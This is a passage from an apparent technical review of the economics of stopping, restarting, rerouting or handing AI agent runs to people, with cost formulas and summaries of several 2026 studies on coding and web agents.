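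In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studied a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one, and derived an upper limit on the extra cost caused by inaccurate probabilities. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule. This seems plausible, although an upper limit doesn't show how much miscalibration adds to the cost in a typical case.

A prediction error matters only if it changes the decision, and then it costs more the further the run's true chance of success is from the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, wrongly stopping a run with a 6% chance of success costs $0.10 on average, while wrongly stopping one with a 60% chance costs $5.50. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train a rule that decides how many tools to give an agent before it starts, weighting each training mistake by the payoff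 it would lose. In all ten settings of the paper's main comparison, the rule earned more than a predictor with the same inputs and a plain threshold. The paper doesn't apply the method to stopping agents midway, but an operator could weight a success predictor's training data in the same way.

### The option to stop later

The $c/V$ rule compares halting now with finishing the run whatever happens. In practice, the agent can take one more step and stop then if the result is unfavorable.

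Suppose an agent halfway through a run has a 4% chance of success, and success is worth $10. Finishing would cost $0.50 and be worth $0.40 on average, so under the rule the operator should halt the run. But the agent's next step is a test that costs $0.05 of that $0.50. One time in five, the result is encouraging and the chance of success rises to 20%. Otherwise it falls to zero. After an encouraging result, finishing is worth $0.20 \times 10 - 0.45 = 1.55$ dollars. Running the test is therefore worth $0.2 \times 1.55 - 0.05 = 0.26$ dollars, and the agent should continue. If encouraging results were rarer, the test would still be worth running until the overall chance of success fell to about 0.65%, so the best cutoff in this example is 0.65% instead of 5%.

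This is an extreme case because a single cheap test settles most of the uncertainty. If later checks could never change the decision, the best cutoff would be $c/V$. Later checks can't raise the cutoff above that, because an operator can always ignore them and let the run finish, which is worth $pV - c$.

To calculate the best cutoffs, the operator works backwards from the last check. Let $W_t$ be the value of a run at check $t$ if the operator makes the best decision from then on, and let $k_t$ be the cost of reaching the next check. At the last check, $W = \max\{0,\ pV-c\}$. At every earlier one,

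$$W_t = \max\{0,\ E[W_{t+1}] - k_t\}.$$

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives a similar formula for a model that chooses how much internal computation to do. The paper notes that stopping should be compared with the best later outcome, which may be several steps away, so looking only one step ahead can end the work too early.

Shaikh calls the difference between the two rules the option value of continuing. Waiting can be useful even though a well-calibrated prediction doesn't rise or fall on average as the run goes on. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, which has value even if nobody expects the stock to rise, because its owner can wait and use it only if the price is right. Shaikh proves that the best rule is still a cutoff at each step if the signals are independent once the outcome is known. The experiment with real models used a constant cutoff, so it doesn't show how much money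 the full calculation would save.

Davidov and colleagues give the most detailed analysis of the option value for language models. They assign a reward of 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a wrong one, and a fixed $r$ to giving up. The language model gives up when its chance of success falls below $r$, so $r$ plays the same role as $c/V$. However, they include no charge per token, and $r$ is the same whether the model gives up early or late, even though an agent saves less the later it stops. They suggest extending the theory so that the reward depends on how far the work has progressed.

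They prove that, with exact probabilities, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, and does better if it ever fires. But it can do worse than a single check at some later step $k$, because some runs recover. The most it can lose by comparison is

$$E\big[\mathbf{1}\{\tau < k\}\,\max(p_k - r,\ 0)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the step at which the rule gives up and $p_k$ is what the chance of success would have been at step $k$. For instance, if $r$ is 0.05, a run might fall to 0.03 at step 3 and recover to 0.40 by step 10. The rule gives up at step 3 and loses the recovery. In their slides, Davidov and colleagues call this term the "bounce-back correction".

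They also prove that the rule is optimal if the model already reasons as well as possible. Such a model never chooses a token that lowers its chance of success, so that chance never changes and waiting has no benefit. This result doesn't carry over to agents that use tools, because even an agent that always chooses the best action can have bad luck, such as a search that misses the right page, and then recover.

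In the experiments, checking at every token worked much better than deciding from the question alone. Phi-3-mini got 16% of a set of olympiad problems right when it had no trigger for abandoning them. When checking at every token led it to abandon 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided before the model started.

An operator can avoid most of this mathematics by replaying recorded runs with a range of cutoffs and choosing the cutoff with the highest total value after costs. The replay includes the later checks, so its results already reflect the option value. This method also works with uncalibrated scores, since the operator sees the outcome of each cutoff in dollars.

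### Cost per solved task

Many operators can't say what a solved task is worth, but they can still measure cost per solved task, which is total spending divided by the number of tasks solved. *Efficient Agents* (2025) uses an equivalent measure, "cost-of-pass", which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate.

Liang and colleagues give a simple test of whether a trigger lowers this figure. Suppose that running every task to completion costs $C$ and solves $S$ of them. Stopping runs early avoids a share $g$ of the cost, the checks add a share $m$, and false alarms lose a share $r$ of the solutions (not the reward $r$ above). Spending becomes $C(1-g+m)$ and the number of solutions becomes $S(1-r)$, so the cost per solved task changes by the factor

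$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r}.$$

This is less than 1 exactly when $g > m + r$. The saving must exceed the cost of monitoring plus the false-alarm rate.

In the running example, the trigger saves 9.5% of the spending and stops 5% of the good runs. If the checks are free, the factor is $0.905/0.95 = 0.953$, so the cost per solved task falls by 4.7%. If the checks cost $90, as in the earlier calculation of five checks at two cents each, $m$ is 9% and the cost per solved task rises by 4.7%.

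The same formula explains why Claude Opus 5 lost money as a judge on SWE-bench Verified. Its $g$ was 16.0% and its $m$ was 44.9%, as reported earlier, and it stopped 4.3% of the good runs. The factor is $(1-0.160+0.449)/(1-0.043) = 1.347$, so each solved task cost 34.7% more. With the same checks and false alarms, it would have had to save 49.2% instead of 16.0% to break even.

### When the measures disagree

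A trigger can lower the cost per solved task and still leave the operator worse off, as in the running example. The figures below assume that checks are free.

| | No trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 600 | 570 |
| Spending | $1,000 | $905 |
| Cost per solved task | $1.67 | $1.59 |
| Net value of the 1,000 tasks | $5,000 | $4,795 |
| Tasks solved if the company spends $1,000 | 600 | about 630 |

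On the original 1,000 tasks, the trigger saves the company $95 but loses 30 solutions worth $10 each, for a net loss of $205. If the company can spend the $95 on more tasks of the same kind, its $1,000 pays for about 1,105 runs. 57% of them succeed, which gives the company about 630 solutions instead of 600.

Net value is the right measure when the list of tasks is fixed, such as a company's own bug reports. If a false alarm stops a run that would have fixed one bug, fixing a different bug doesn't make up for it. Cost per solved task is the right measure when the budget is fixed, there are more tasks than it can pay for, and one solution is as good as another. A team collecting solved programming problems to train a model may be in this position.

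Cost per solved task implicitly values a lost solution at $1.67, the average cost of getting another one without the trigger, while net value uses the full $10. In this example, the trigger is worth using on a fixed list of tasks only if a solution is worth less than $95/30, or $3.17.

### What StopLoss saved

Liang and colleagues report the cost per solved task. The table adds the number of solutions lost and the money saved per lost solution, after subtracting the cost of the checks. The savings figure is calculated from their published results. On a fixed list of tasks, the trigger is financially worthwhile only if a solution is worth no more than that figure.

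| Benchmark and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Good runs kept | Failing runs stopped | Solutions lost | Saved per lost solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% | 3 of 306 | about $0.52 |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% | 40 of 144 | about $0.27 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% | 0 of 326 | – |
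| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% | 9 of 107 | about $15 to $20 |

The trigger achieved a 24.2% reduction on Pro, compared with 4.5% on Verified, but it lost more than a quarter of the solutions on Pro. A company with a set list of tasks would have gained only if each bug fix was worth less than 27 cents to it. GPT-5.6 Luna cost only about seven cents a run on Verified and eleven on Pro, so there was little money to save. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost roughly $2 a run on Pro, so the same kind of trigger could be worth using even if each solution was worth $10.

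The choice of measure can also change which trigger is best. On Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using Claude Opus 5 as a judge lowered the cost per solved task by 26.5%, less than StopLoss did, but lost five solutions instead of nine. If each solution is worth $10, the judge would have had a higher net value on those runs. The difference is only four solutions, and all the Pro tasks come from three code repositories, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

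The 4.5% saving on Verified also depends on very few runs. The trigger stopped only nine of the 425 runs, six of which would have failed. In the full set of 499 runs, three stops accounted for about two thirds of the savings from correct stops. The 4.5% saving would also disappear if checks cost about 3.8 times the estimated price. On Pro, both savings would not disappear even if checks cost ten times as much.

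Cost per solved task doesn't show most of this on its own. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recommends reporting it with the success rate, the cost of failures and the token budget. An operator comparing triggers should also ask how many solutions each one lost.

### Costs that token counts leave out

Liang and colleagues warn that early stopping can silently reduce an agent's success rate. In the running example, the company's bill falls by 9.5% and the failure rate among completed runs falls from 40% to about 30%. Both figures look like improvements, but neither reflects the 30 lost solutions.

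But a user who sees an agent give up on a task it could have solved may stop using it for similar tasks, and the operator then loses more than one $10 solution. Davidov and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that users may assume the system always gives up when it is unsure and stop checking the answers it does give. They also note that a system might give up more often on some kinds of problems or for some groups of users.

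Stopping an agent midway can also leave half-finished changes that somebody has to undo or complete. A run that continues and fails may leave a mess too, so only the extra clean-up caused by stopping counts against the trigger.

Stopping becomes more attractive when the cost of wrong results is also included. The $c/V$ rule treats a failed run as useless but harmless, which is reasonable if tests catch every failure before anyone uses the result. If a wrong result reaches a customer, the damage may cost far more than the run. In the running example, the trigger prevents 160 failed results, so it raises net value if each would have done more than $1.28 of damage.

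An operator who can estimate these effects in dollars, even roughly, can include them in the cutoff. The examples below assume $V = \$10$ and $c = \$0.50$, and leave out the option to stop later.

| Additional cost | Halt when $p$ is below | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | $c/V$ | 0.05 |
| Each good run stopped costs a further $t$ in lost trust | $c/(V+t)$ | 0.033 if $t$ is $5 |
| Each stop costs $d$ in extra clean-up | $(c-d)/V$ | 0.02 if $d$ is $0.30 |
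| Each wrong result does damage $L$ | $(c+L)/(V+L)$ | 0.21 if $L$ is $2 |

In this example, if wrong results do no damage and clean-up costs $0.50 or more, halting halfway through never saves money, however low the agent's chance of success. If each wrong result does $2 of damage and there is no clean-up, halting saves money even for a run with a one-in-five chance of success.

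## Restarting the run or switching to another model

If an alarm only halts the run, the $c/V$ rule lets almost every run continue, because an abandoned task is worth nothing. An alarm that starts a new attempt gives the operator a second chance at the same reward, so stopping can be worthwhile even when a run is going fairly well.

### The rule for one restart

Suppose a fresh attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $q$. Finishing the current run is worth $pV - c$ on average, and starting again is worth $qV - C$. The agent should continue only if

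$$p > q - \frac{C-c}{V}.$$

In the running example, success is worth $10, and a fresh attempt costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. Halfway through a run, with $0.50 left to spend, the cutoff is $0.6 - 0.05 = 0.55$, compared with 0.05 for plain halting. A run with a 40% chance of success at that point is worth $3.50 if it continues, but a new attempt is worth $5. The cutoff falls only slightly during a run, from 0.6 at the start to 0.5 near the end.

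The rule applies only if a fresh attempt is worth its cost, meaning $q > C/V$. Otherwise the operator should halt the run without restarting it, and the cutoff is $c/V$ again. The rule also assumes that the second attempt runs to the end and uses nothing from the first. If the operator responds to an alarm by handing the task to another model, $q$ and $C$ are that model's success rate and cost.

Programs for hard search problems use a similar comparison. *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2013) describes a solver that monitors a run for a set number of steps, predicts the remaining time, and restarts if a new run should finish sooner. On one problem, the expected solution time was 27,000 steps with this method, compared with 38,000 with the best fixed cutoff.

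### An alarm is also evidence about the task

The 60% in the example is the agent's average over all tasks. But a failing run suggests its task is harder than average, so a fresh attempt after an alarm will succeed less often. If $q$ is really 0.3, the cutoff halfway through falls from 0.55 to 0.25.

The size of the drop depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the trigger in the example has the same error rates on every kind of task. It stops 190 runs. Restarting them costs $190, while letting them finish costs another $95 and solves 30 tasks.

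| Mix of tasks | Success rate of fresh attempts after an alarm | Tasks solved by restarting | Net gain over letting the runs finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 114 | $745 |
| It has a 90% chance on half the tasks and 30% on the rest | 43% | about 83 | about $430 |
| It always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 16% | 30 | −$95 |

The trigger's error rates are the same in all three rows, so the operator can't use them to decide whether to restart. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) therefore evaluates restart monitors by the value of the decisions they lead to.

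Wang and colleagues restarted Qwen3.6-27B from scratch on the tasks where FailFast had stopped it, which gained almost nothing over letting the original runs continue. The agent normally solves 66.6% of tasks, but by calculation from their published figures, about 42% of the fresh attempts succeeded when the target false-alarm rate was 25%, and about 33% when it was 10%. The original runs would have succeeded about 41% and 30% of the time.

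An operator with several recorded attempts per task can estimate $q$ without new runs. They find the runs on which the trigger would have fired and calculate how often the other attempts at the same tasks succeeded. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) adds a control that restarts the same share of runs at the same point but chooses them at random. If the learned trigger does better than this control, it may be choosing tasks on which restarts work well, or it may be stopping the weaker attempts at each task. Hathidara's agent learned to recognise hard tasks but not bad attempts, so it would have gained little from the second effect.

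A restart can also come too late. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared restart policies offline on 60 recorded runs, where the new attempt had to fit into what remained of a fixed budget. Restarts triggered by an OpenAI o3 judge came at step 42 on average, which left little of the budget for the new attempt. Restarting every run at step 10 instead threw away runs that would have succeeded.

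### Restarting with the interrupted edits

Restarting from scratch gave weak results, so Wang and colleagues developed RestartSmart, which gives the new attempt the code changes from the old one. It uses the FailFast monitor, whose training labels include the final verdict and intermediate test results that measure progress during the run. To get the intermediate results, they replayed each recorded run's commands, extracted the code at each stage, and measured how many of the tests that the fix should repair already passed.

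After an alarm, RestartSmart lets the agent continue until it has made an edit and then gone five steps without making another. It then restarts the same model with an empty transcript and the original code. The new attempt can use a command to inspect, apply or remove the old edits, and its instructions warn that those edits may be wrong.

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved. The figures in brackets are the extra tokens used, as a percentage of the tokens the agent uses without a trigger.

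| Agent | Target false-alarm rate | No trigger | Restart from scratch | Restart with edits available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 48.2% | 50.8% (+12.1%) | 52.2% (+36.9%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 48.2% | 49.8% (+12.1%) | 52.0% (+39.2%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 66.6% | 67.2% (+17.8%) | 69.8% (+30.3%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 66.6% | 66.8% (+18.2%) | 71.8% (+43.8%) |
| Gemma4-31B | 10% | 62.2% | 64.0% (+7.2%) | 65.2% (+20.5%) |
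| Gemma4-31B | 25% | 62.2% | 63.6% (+9.8%) | 65.2% (+36.9%) |

For each agent, Wang and colleagues used 500 recorded first attempts, five at each of 100 tasks, and ran the restarts live. The gains over using no trigger were statistically significant for all three agents. The advantage over restarting from scratch was significant for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three agents combined, but not for either of the other two agents alone.

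The extra solutions require many more tokens. In the best result, Qwen3.6-27B solved 26 more tasks out of 500 but used as many extra tokens as 219 average runs, or about 8.4 runs per extra solution. At $1 a run, each extra solution would cost about $8.40, which is worthwhile if a solution is worth $10 but not if it is worth $5.

Wang and colleagues didn't test whether plain repeated sampling, which runs several full attempts and picks one, would have solved more tasks with the same number of tokens. Repeated sampling would also need a way to recognise the best attempt, because the agent can't see the hidden tests.

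An operator could also let the agent continue and give it advice. Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, points out errors as the agent works. The share of tasks solved rose by 4.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 3.2 for Qwen3.6-27B, though both changes were of borderline statistical significance.

### Handing over to a stronger model

A stronger model may solve tasks that the first model would fail on every attempt. In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) start each coding task with a cheap model and let it work for one to four turns. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters then reads the transcript and predicts how likely the cheap model is to succeed. If that probability is too low, an expensive model starts again from the original task description. Son and colleagues don't pass on the transcript because a weak model's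 reasoning can bias a stronger one towards the same mistakes.

Their theoretical rule for switching is the restart rule with the stronger model's $q$ and $C$. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini solved 55.6% of tasks at about 3 cents each, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% at about 78 cents. With these averages, the operator should switch when GPT-5 mini's chance of success is below about 0.63 if a solution is worth $10, or 0.33 if it is worth $2. If it is worth $1, the operator should never switch. These cutoffs are somewhat too high, since tasks hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. In the experiments, Son and colleagues treat the stronger model's success rate as constant and tune a single cutoff on past tasks.

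They evaluated the method by replaying recorded runs. Their main measure is the area under a curve of tasks solved against cost, scaled so that always using the weak model is at (0, 0) and always using the strong one is at (1, 1). A straight line between those points has an area of 0.5. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the weak model, predicting after two turns gave an area of 0.780, compared with 0.627 when predicting from the task description alone.

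This evidence has some weaknesses. The test had only 100 tasks, and the other 400 tasks in the benchmark were in the training data. The predictor's AUC was only about 0.6, no better than the AUC of the version that read only the task description. Routing can improve without a higher AUC, because the best choice depends on the difference between the two models' chances of success, but with 100 tasks some of the gain could be luck. On a second set of tasks, from code repositories outside the training data, the router for GPT-5 mini did worse than the description-only version.

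Son and colleagues compared their router with randomly assigning tasks to the two models at the same cost, but not with repeated sampling. One Gemini attempt costs about as much as 24 GPT-5 mini attempts, so sampling GPT-5 mini repeatedly could be a strong alternative where the operator can check the results.

In *ATROPOS*, Kim and Yoo (2026) give the new model the full transcript when they switch from a small model to a larger one. They studied three agents that make five or ten attempts at each bug. Two look for the faulty code and vote on its location, and the third writes patches. Kim and Yoo combine the attempts into a graph, in which each node is a distinct action or a group of similar ones, and each link records how often one follows another. A graph neural network then predicts whether the attempts will produce a correct result. If it predicts failure halfway through, the unfinished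 attempts continue on the larger model.

The last column below, which is not from the paper, shows the expected result of randomly assigning each task to the small or large model from the start, with the split chosen so that the total cost matches that of ATROPOS.

| Agent | Small model alone | ATROPOS | Large model alone | Random assignment at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFL, 428 bugs | 120 ($3) | 171 ($69) | 230 ($289) | about 146 |
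| AutoCodeRover, 500 bugs | 111 ($130) | 160 ($442) | 206 ($531) | about 185 |
| RepairAgent, 305 bugs | 117 ($323) | 146 ($1,617) | 185 ($2,498) | about 157 |

For AutoFL, ATROPOS located 25 more bugs than random assignment would have. For AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent, random assignment would have done better. Kim and Yoo explain that GPT-4, the large model for AutoCodeRover, often finishes within a few steps, so the small model's work adds cost without replacing much of GPT-4's. The RepairAgent comparison is less certain because they ran its large model only once per bug and extrapolated to ten attempts.

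Kim and Yoo ran the larger models from the midpoint of recorded attempts. They only simulated a second version, using existing recordings, in which some attempts finish on the small model and the rest run from scratch on the large one. They didn't compare either version with spending the same money on more attempts by the small model.

### Several attempts at one task

When the operator plans several attempts and will keep the best, a run can be worth stopping even if it is likely to produce a decent result. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, predict how much an attempt will improve on what the operator already has. If the best score so far is $r$ and the current attempt will end with score $Y$, the expected gain is

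$$E[\max(Y-r,\ 0)].$$

GainCtrl stops an attempt when its predicted gain over the best earlier score is at or below a threshold, then starts the next attempt from scratch. If the best earlier score is 0.8, an attempt that is certain to score 0.7 has an expected gain of zero. An attempt with a 10% chance of scoring 1.0 and a 90% chance of scoring 0.2 has an expected gain of 0.02, so it is the better one to continue. If scores are only 0 or 1 and the task ends at the first success, the expected gain is the chance of success.

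The predictor is a set of decision trees that uses the agent's actions and simple statistics from the run. Each check takes about 7 to 12 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Zhao and colleagues tested it with three agent models in WebShop, ALFWorld and the text game ScienceWorld, which is about science experiments and awards partial scores. They recorded 15 attempts at each of 200 test tasks per environment and replayed the attempts in different orders.

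Given the same token budget, equal to what five full attempts per task would use, GainCtrl scored higher than plain repeated sampling in all nine combinations of model and environment. The gains ranged from 1.7 to 9.1 points out of 100. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's average score in ALFWorld was 70.2 with repeated sampling and 79.4 with GainCtrl.

In the same comparison, GainCtrl beat an adapted version of FailFast by 0.3 to 9.9 points. FailFast did worse than plain repeated sampling in three of the nine combinations. However, the adapted version had neither the intermediate test results nor RestartSmart's edits, and it treated every partial score as a failure. The two methods also chose their thresholds differently. When Zhao and colleagues allowed both methods the same loss of quality, GainCtrl generally kept its advantage at 1% and 2%, but results were mixed at 10%.

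These environments return a score for every attempt, so the operator knows which one to keep and when to stop. A coding agent with hidden tests has no such score, and choosing the wrong attempt could cancel the gain. The token counts also leave out the resources needed to run the environment and reset it between attempts.

### What to keep from the old run

An interrupted run leaves changes to the environment, such as edited code, and a transcript of how the agent made them. The next agent can test the edits directly. The transcript may contain useful findings, but it also contains the assumptions that misled the first agent, and a model that continues from it may accept them.

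*The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied coding agents that switch models midway. A stronger model that continued from a weaker model's full transcript recovered less than half of its quality advantage, and restarting with the stronger model could be better. Removing the transcript improved quality most, while condensing it saved more money. ATROPOS, which passes on the full transcript, similarly recovered 43% to 52% of the difference between its small and large models.

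When a cheaper, weaker model took over from a stronger one, however, removing the transcript but keeping the code edits lowered quality. The stronger model's reasoning was apparently still useful to the weaker one.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a restart with the same model should keep the old run's edits and drop its transcript. They also found that giving the new attempt a written summary of the old run tended to make it repeat the same faulty reasoning. With Qwen3.6-27B and a 25% target, making the edits available produced 25 more successes than restarting from scratch. Their figures imply that 15 of these were runs that would have succeeded without the alarm, and 10 were runs that would have failed. Most of the gain therefore came from repairing the damage from false alarms, so keeping the edits should help less when nearly all alarms are correct.

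The agent should also finish its edits before the run is stopped. When Wang and colleagues stopped runs as soon as the alarm went off, 18.8% of the good runs they stopped failed after the restart, compared with 8.8% when they waited for the agent to finish editing.

A new run can discard the old work entirely only if the environment can return to its starting state. This is easy for a copy of a code repository, but not for a customer database or a mailbox. In those cases, the new run needs at least a list of what the old one changed, or it may send the same email twice.

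## Handing the run to a person

A person can often finish a task that every available model would fail, but a person's time usually costs more than another attempt. The threshold for a handoff therefore depends on the person's skill and cost. It also depends on how much damage an unnoticed wrong result would do, since preventing such results is often the main reason to involve a person.

### The handoff threshold

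Suppose a person who takes over succeeds with probability $h$ and costs $k$. As before, a solved task is worth $V$, and the agent needs another $c$ to finish the run and will succeed with probability $p$. If the agent fails, nobody notices, and the wrong result does damage $D$. A person who fails reports the failure, so it does no damage. Finishing the run is then worth $pV - c - (1-p)D$ on average, and handing it over is worth $hV - k$. The agent should continue only if

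$$p > \frac{hV - k + c + D}{V + D}.$$

In the running example, a solved task is worth $10, and halfway through a run the agent has $0.50 left to spend. If a person solves 95% of the tasks at $4 each, the run should go to a person when its chance of success is below 60% if unnoticed failures do no damage, or below 87% if each does $20 of damage. A run with a 70% chance of success should therefore continue in the first case but go to a person in the second.

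Only undetected failures count towards $D$. If tests catch 90% of wrong results before anyone uses them, the average damage per failure falls from $20 to $2, which lowers the cutoff to 0.67.

Handing over is better than halting whenever $hV > k$, which in this example means whenever the person costs less than $9.50. Whether it is also better than restarting depends on how much damage unnoticed failures do. If failures are harmless, a fresh attempt that costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time is worth $5, almost as much as the $5.50 from a handoff. If each unnoticed failure does $20 of damage, the fresh attempt is worth −$3 and the handoff is still worth $5.50.

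The trigger in the running example stops 190 runs. Handing them all to a person would cost $760 and solve about 180 tasks, for a net value of $1,045. Letting the agent finish them would be worth $205, which the handoff would match even if the person solved only 51% of the tasks. This margin matters because tasks the agent fails may also be harder than average for people. An operator should therefore estimate $h$ and $k$ from runs that the trigger has stopped, rather than from the person's usual work.

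### Slow, tired and badly placed reviewers

The 0.60 cutoff assumes that the person taking over is rested, is available immediately, and finds the task in good order. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. The costs are invented, like the others in the example.

| Situation | Cutoff if $D$ is $0 | Cutoff if $D$ is $20 |
|---|---|---|
| The person is rested and free at once | 0.60 | 0.87 |
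| The task waits four hours, at $0.50 an hour | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The person is tired and solves only 80% of tasks, but notices the failures | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| The person is tired, solves 80% and doesn't notice the failures | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| The agent has left a mess that takes $3 to repair | 0.30 | 0.77 |

The cutoff falls in every case because a worse handoff makes continuing more attractive. Unnoticed human failures reduce the value of the handoff by $(1-h)D$. This matters when tired reviewers approve work without really checking it. An operator who assumes that people catch everything would send them too many runs.

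The last row can be misleading. Although an existing mess lowers the cutoff, the risk of creating one is a reason to hand over earlier. If the agent is about to edit a customer database, for example, a handoff now costs $4, but one three steps later may cost $7. The option to stop later lowered the cutoff for halting, but it is worth less here because a later handoff is more expensive.

### What happened at Alibaba

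The best evidence on what people do with an agent's unfinished work comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to work as usual or to supervise an AI agent on some of their chats. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before Alibaba introduced the agent.

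The agent handled only standard problems, which made up about 6% of all chats. A worker supervised each of its chats while also serving other customers. One algorithm monitored the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and another checked whether the request had moved beyond what the agent could handle. Either algorithm could pass the chat to the worker, who could also step in unprompted. These handoffs did not use a predicted chance of success, so the experiment tests what happens after a handoff, not how well a success predictor would time one.

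In chats suitable for the agent, introducing it cut average duration by a reported 16.8% and lowered customer ratings by 0.41 on a five-point scale. It had no clear effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within a week. To compare types of handoff, the researchers matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats handled entirely by workers who didn't have the agent.

| How the agent's chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
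|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the request exceeded the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: the customer showed frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in before any alarm | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

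The paper reports differences in log duration as if they were percentages. In actual percentages, the two kinds of algorithmic escalation lengthened chats by about 21% and 50%, and chats that the agent finished alone were about 48% shorter. Duration includes the agent's part of the chat, so it doesn't directly measure the worker's time.

Workers were good at repairing technical failures. The chats took longer, but customers were as satisfied as if a person had served them from the start. Workers were much less successful once a customer had become angry. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to timing, since emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, and partly to workers giving up. Workers sent 8.9 messages on average after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one, and were less likely to take the initiative, though they showed about as much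 empathy.

The difference in effort is real but small, and it may not explain much of the drop in ratings. A more serious weakness is that chats were matched on the tone of the customer's first message, the type of problem and the worker's past performance, but not on whether the customer became angry later. Customers in emotional escalations had by definition become frustrated, while many in the matched chats presumably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a person too. The random assignment supports the overall effects of introducing the agent, but the differences between types of handoff are less certain.

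The experiment also found a benefit that an operator would miss by counting only the handed-over tasks. Workers who supervised the agent switched away less often from the customers they served themselves, and those customers gave slightly higher ratings, by 0.09 points.

### When several agents need the same person

If $4 buys ten minutes of a person's time, the 190 handoffs in the running example take almost 32 hours of work. Handoffs will often have to wait in a queue, so the cost of each one includes the delay it causes to the others.

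*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem for clarification requests, which require less from a person than full handoffs because the agent keeps the task. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, it can search old records for the answer or do other work on the task, and it can also ask a person shared by all the agents. In each period, the person is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question. An agent can keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

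For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One determines when the agent should ask. The other determines when it should stop searching while it waits for the person. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If $q_n$ is the chance that the next search succeeds after $n$ failures, a waiting agent should search again when

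$$q_n\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > s.$$

Here $s$ is the cost of a search, $\eta$ is the cost of the time the person spends answering, and $w$ is the cost of each period of delay. The average wait is $1/a$ periods, so the bracket contains everything a successful search would save.

In the paper's example, the records contain the answer with probability 0.6, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. A search costs 0.1, an answer from the person costs 1, and each period of delay costs 1. The person is available half the time. An agent that is willing to wait for the person should stop searching after five failed searches. If the person were available only a tenth of the time, the same formula gives seven.

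The threshold for asking a person depends mainly on the penalty for interrupting them. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At 8 it should ask after three failures, and at 60 after six. The threshold for asking can therefore be higher or lower than the threshold for stopping.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a person sooner than an idle one, because it can do that work while it waits. In another of the paper's examples, adding one unit of work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Judging agents by how rarely they ask would penalise them for making the better choice here.

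When several agents are waiting for one person, no score calculated for each task separately can always identify the question to answer first. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent can probably find the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably can't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. But if there is a third task, C, that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

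Wang, Liu and Wang therefore propose a policy that estimates how much the two tasks in each pair delay each other. If neither agent can find its answer or do anything else while it waits, sharing the person costs the smaller of their two delay costs times $1/a$. This cost belongs in $k$ in the handoff formula. If a handoff makes another task wait two extra hours at \$0.50 an hour, $k$ rises by \$1 and the cutoff falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

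In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum, and 18% to 31% lower than with three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a case study of language-model agents carrying out purchasing tasks. The model accounts for slow reviewers, but it assumes that their answers are always correct and that their availability doesn't depend on how many questions came before, so it doesn't account for fatigue.

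### Predicting when a user would step in

Users sometimes take control before any trigger fires, and their past interventions can also serve as training data. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each used a web agent on 20 tasks, half of them standard and half of their own choosing. Users stepped in to correct mistakes, break loops and deal with pages the agent couldn't operate. They also stepped in when the agent ignored a preference, sometimes one they hadn't mentioned until they saw the agent do something else. For example, someone who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may not think to specify a brand. A success predictor trained on whether the agent bought toothpaste would not learn to flag the wrong brand.

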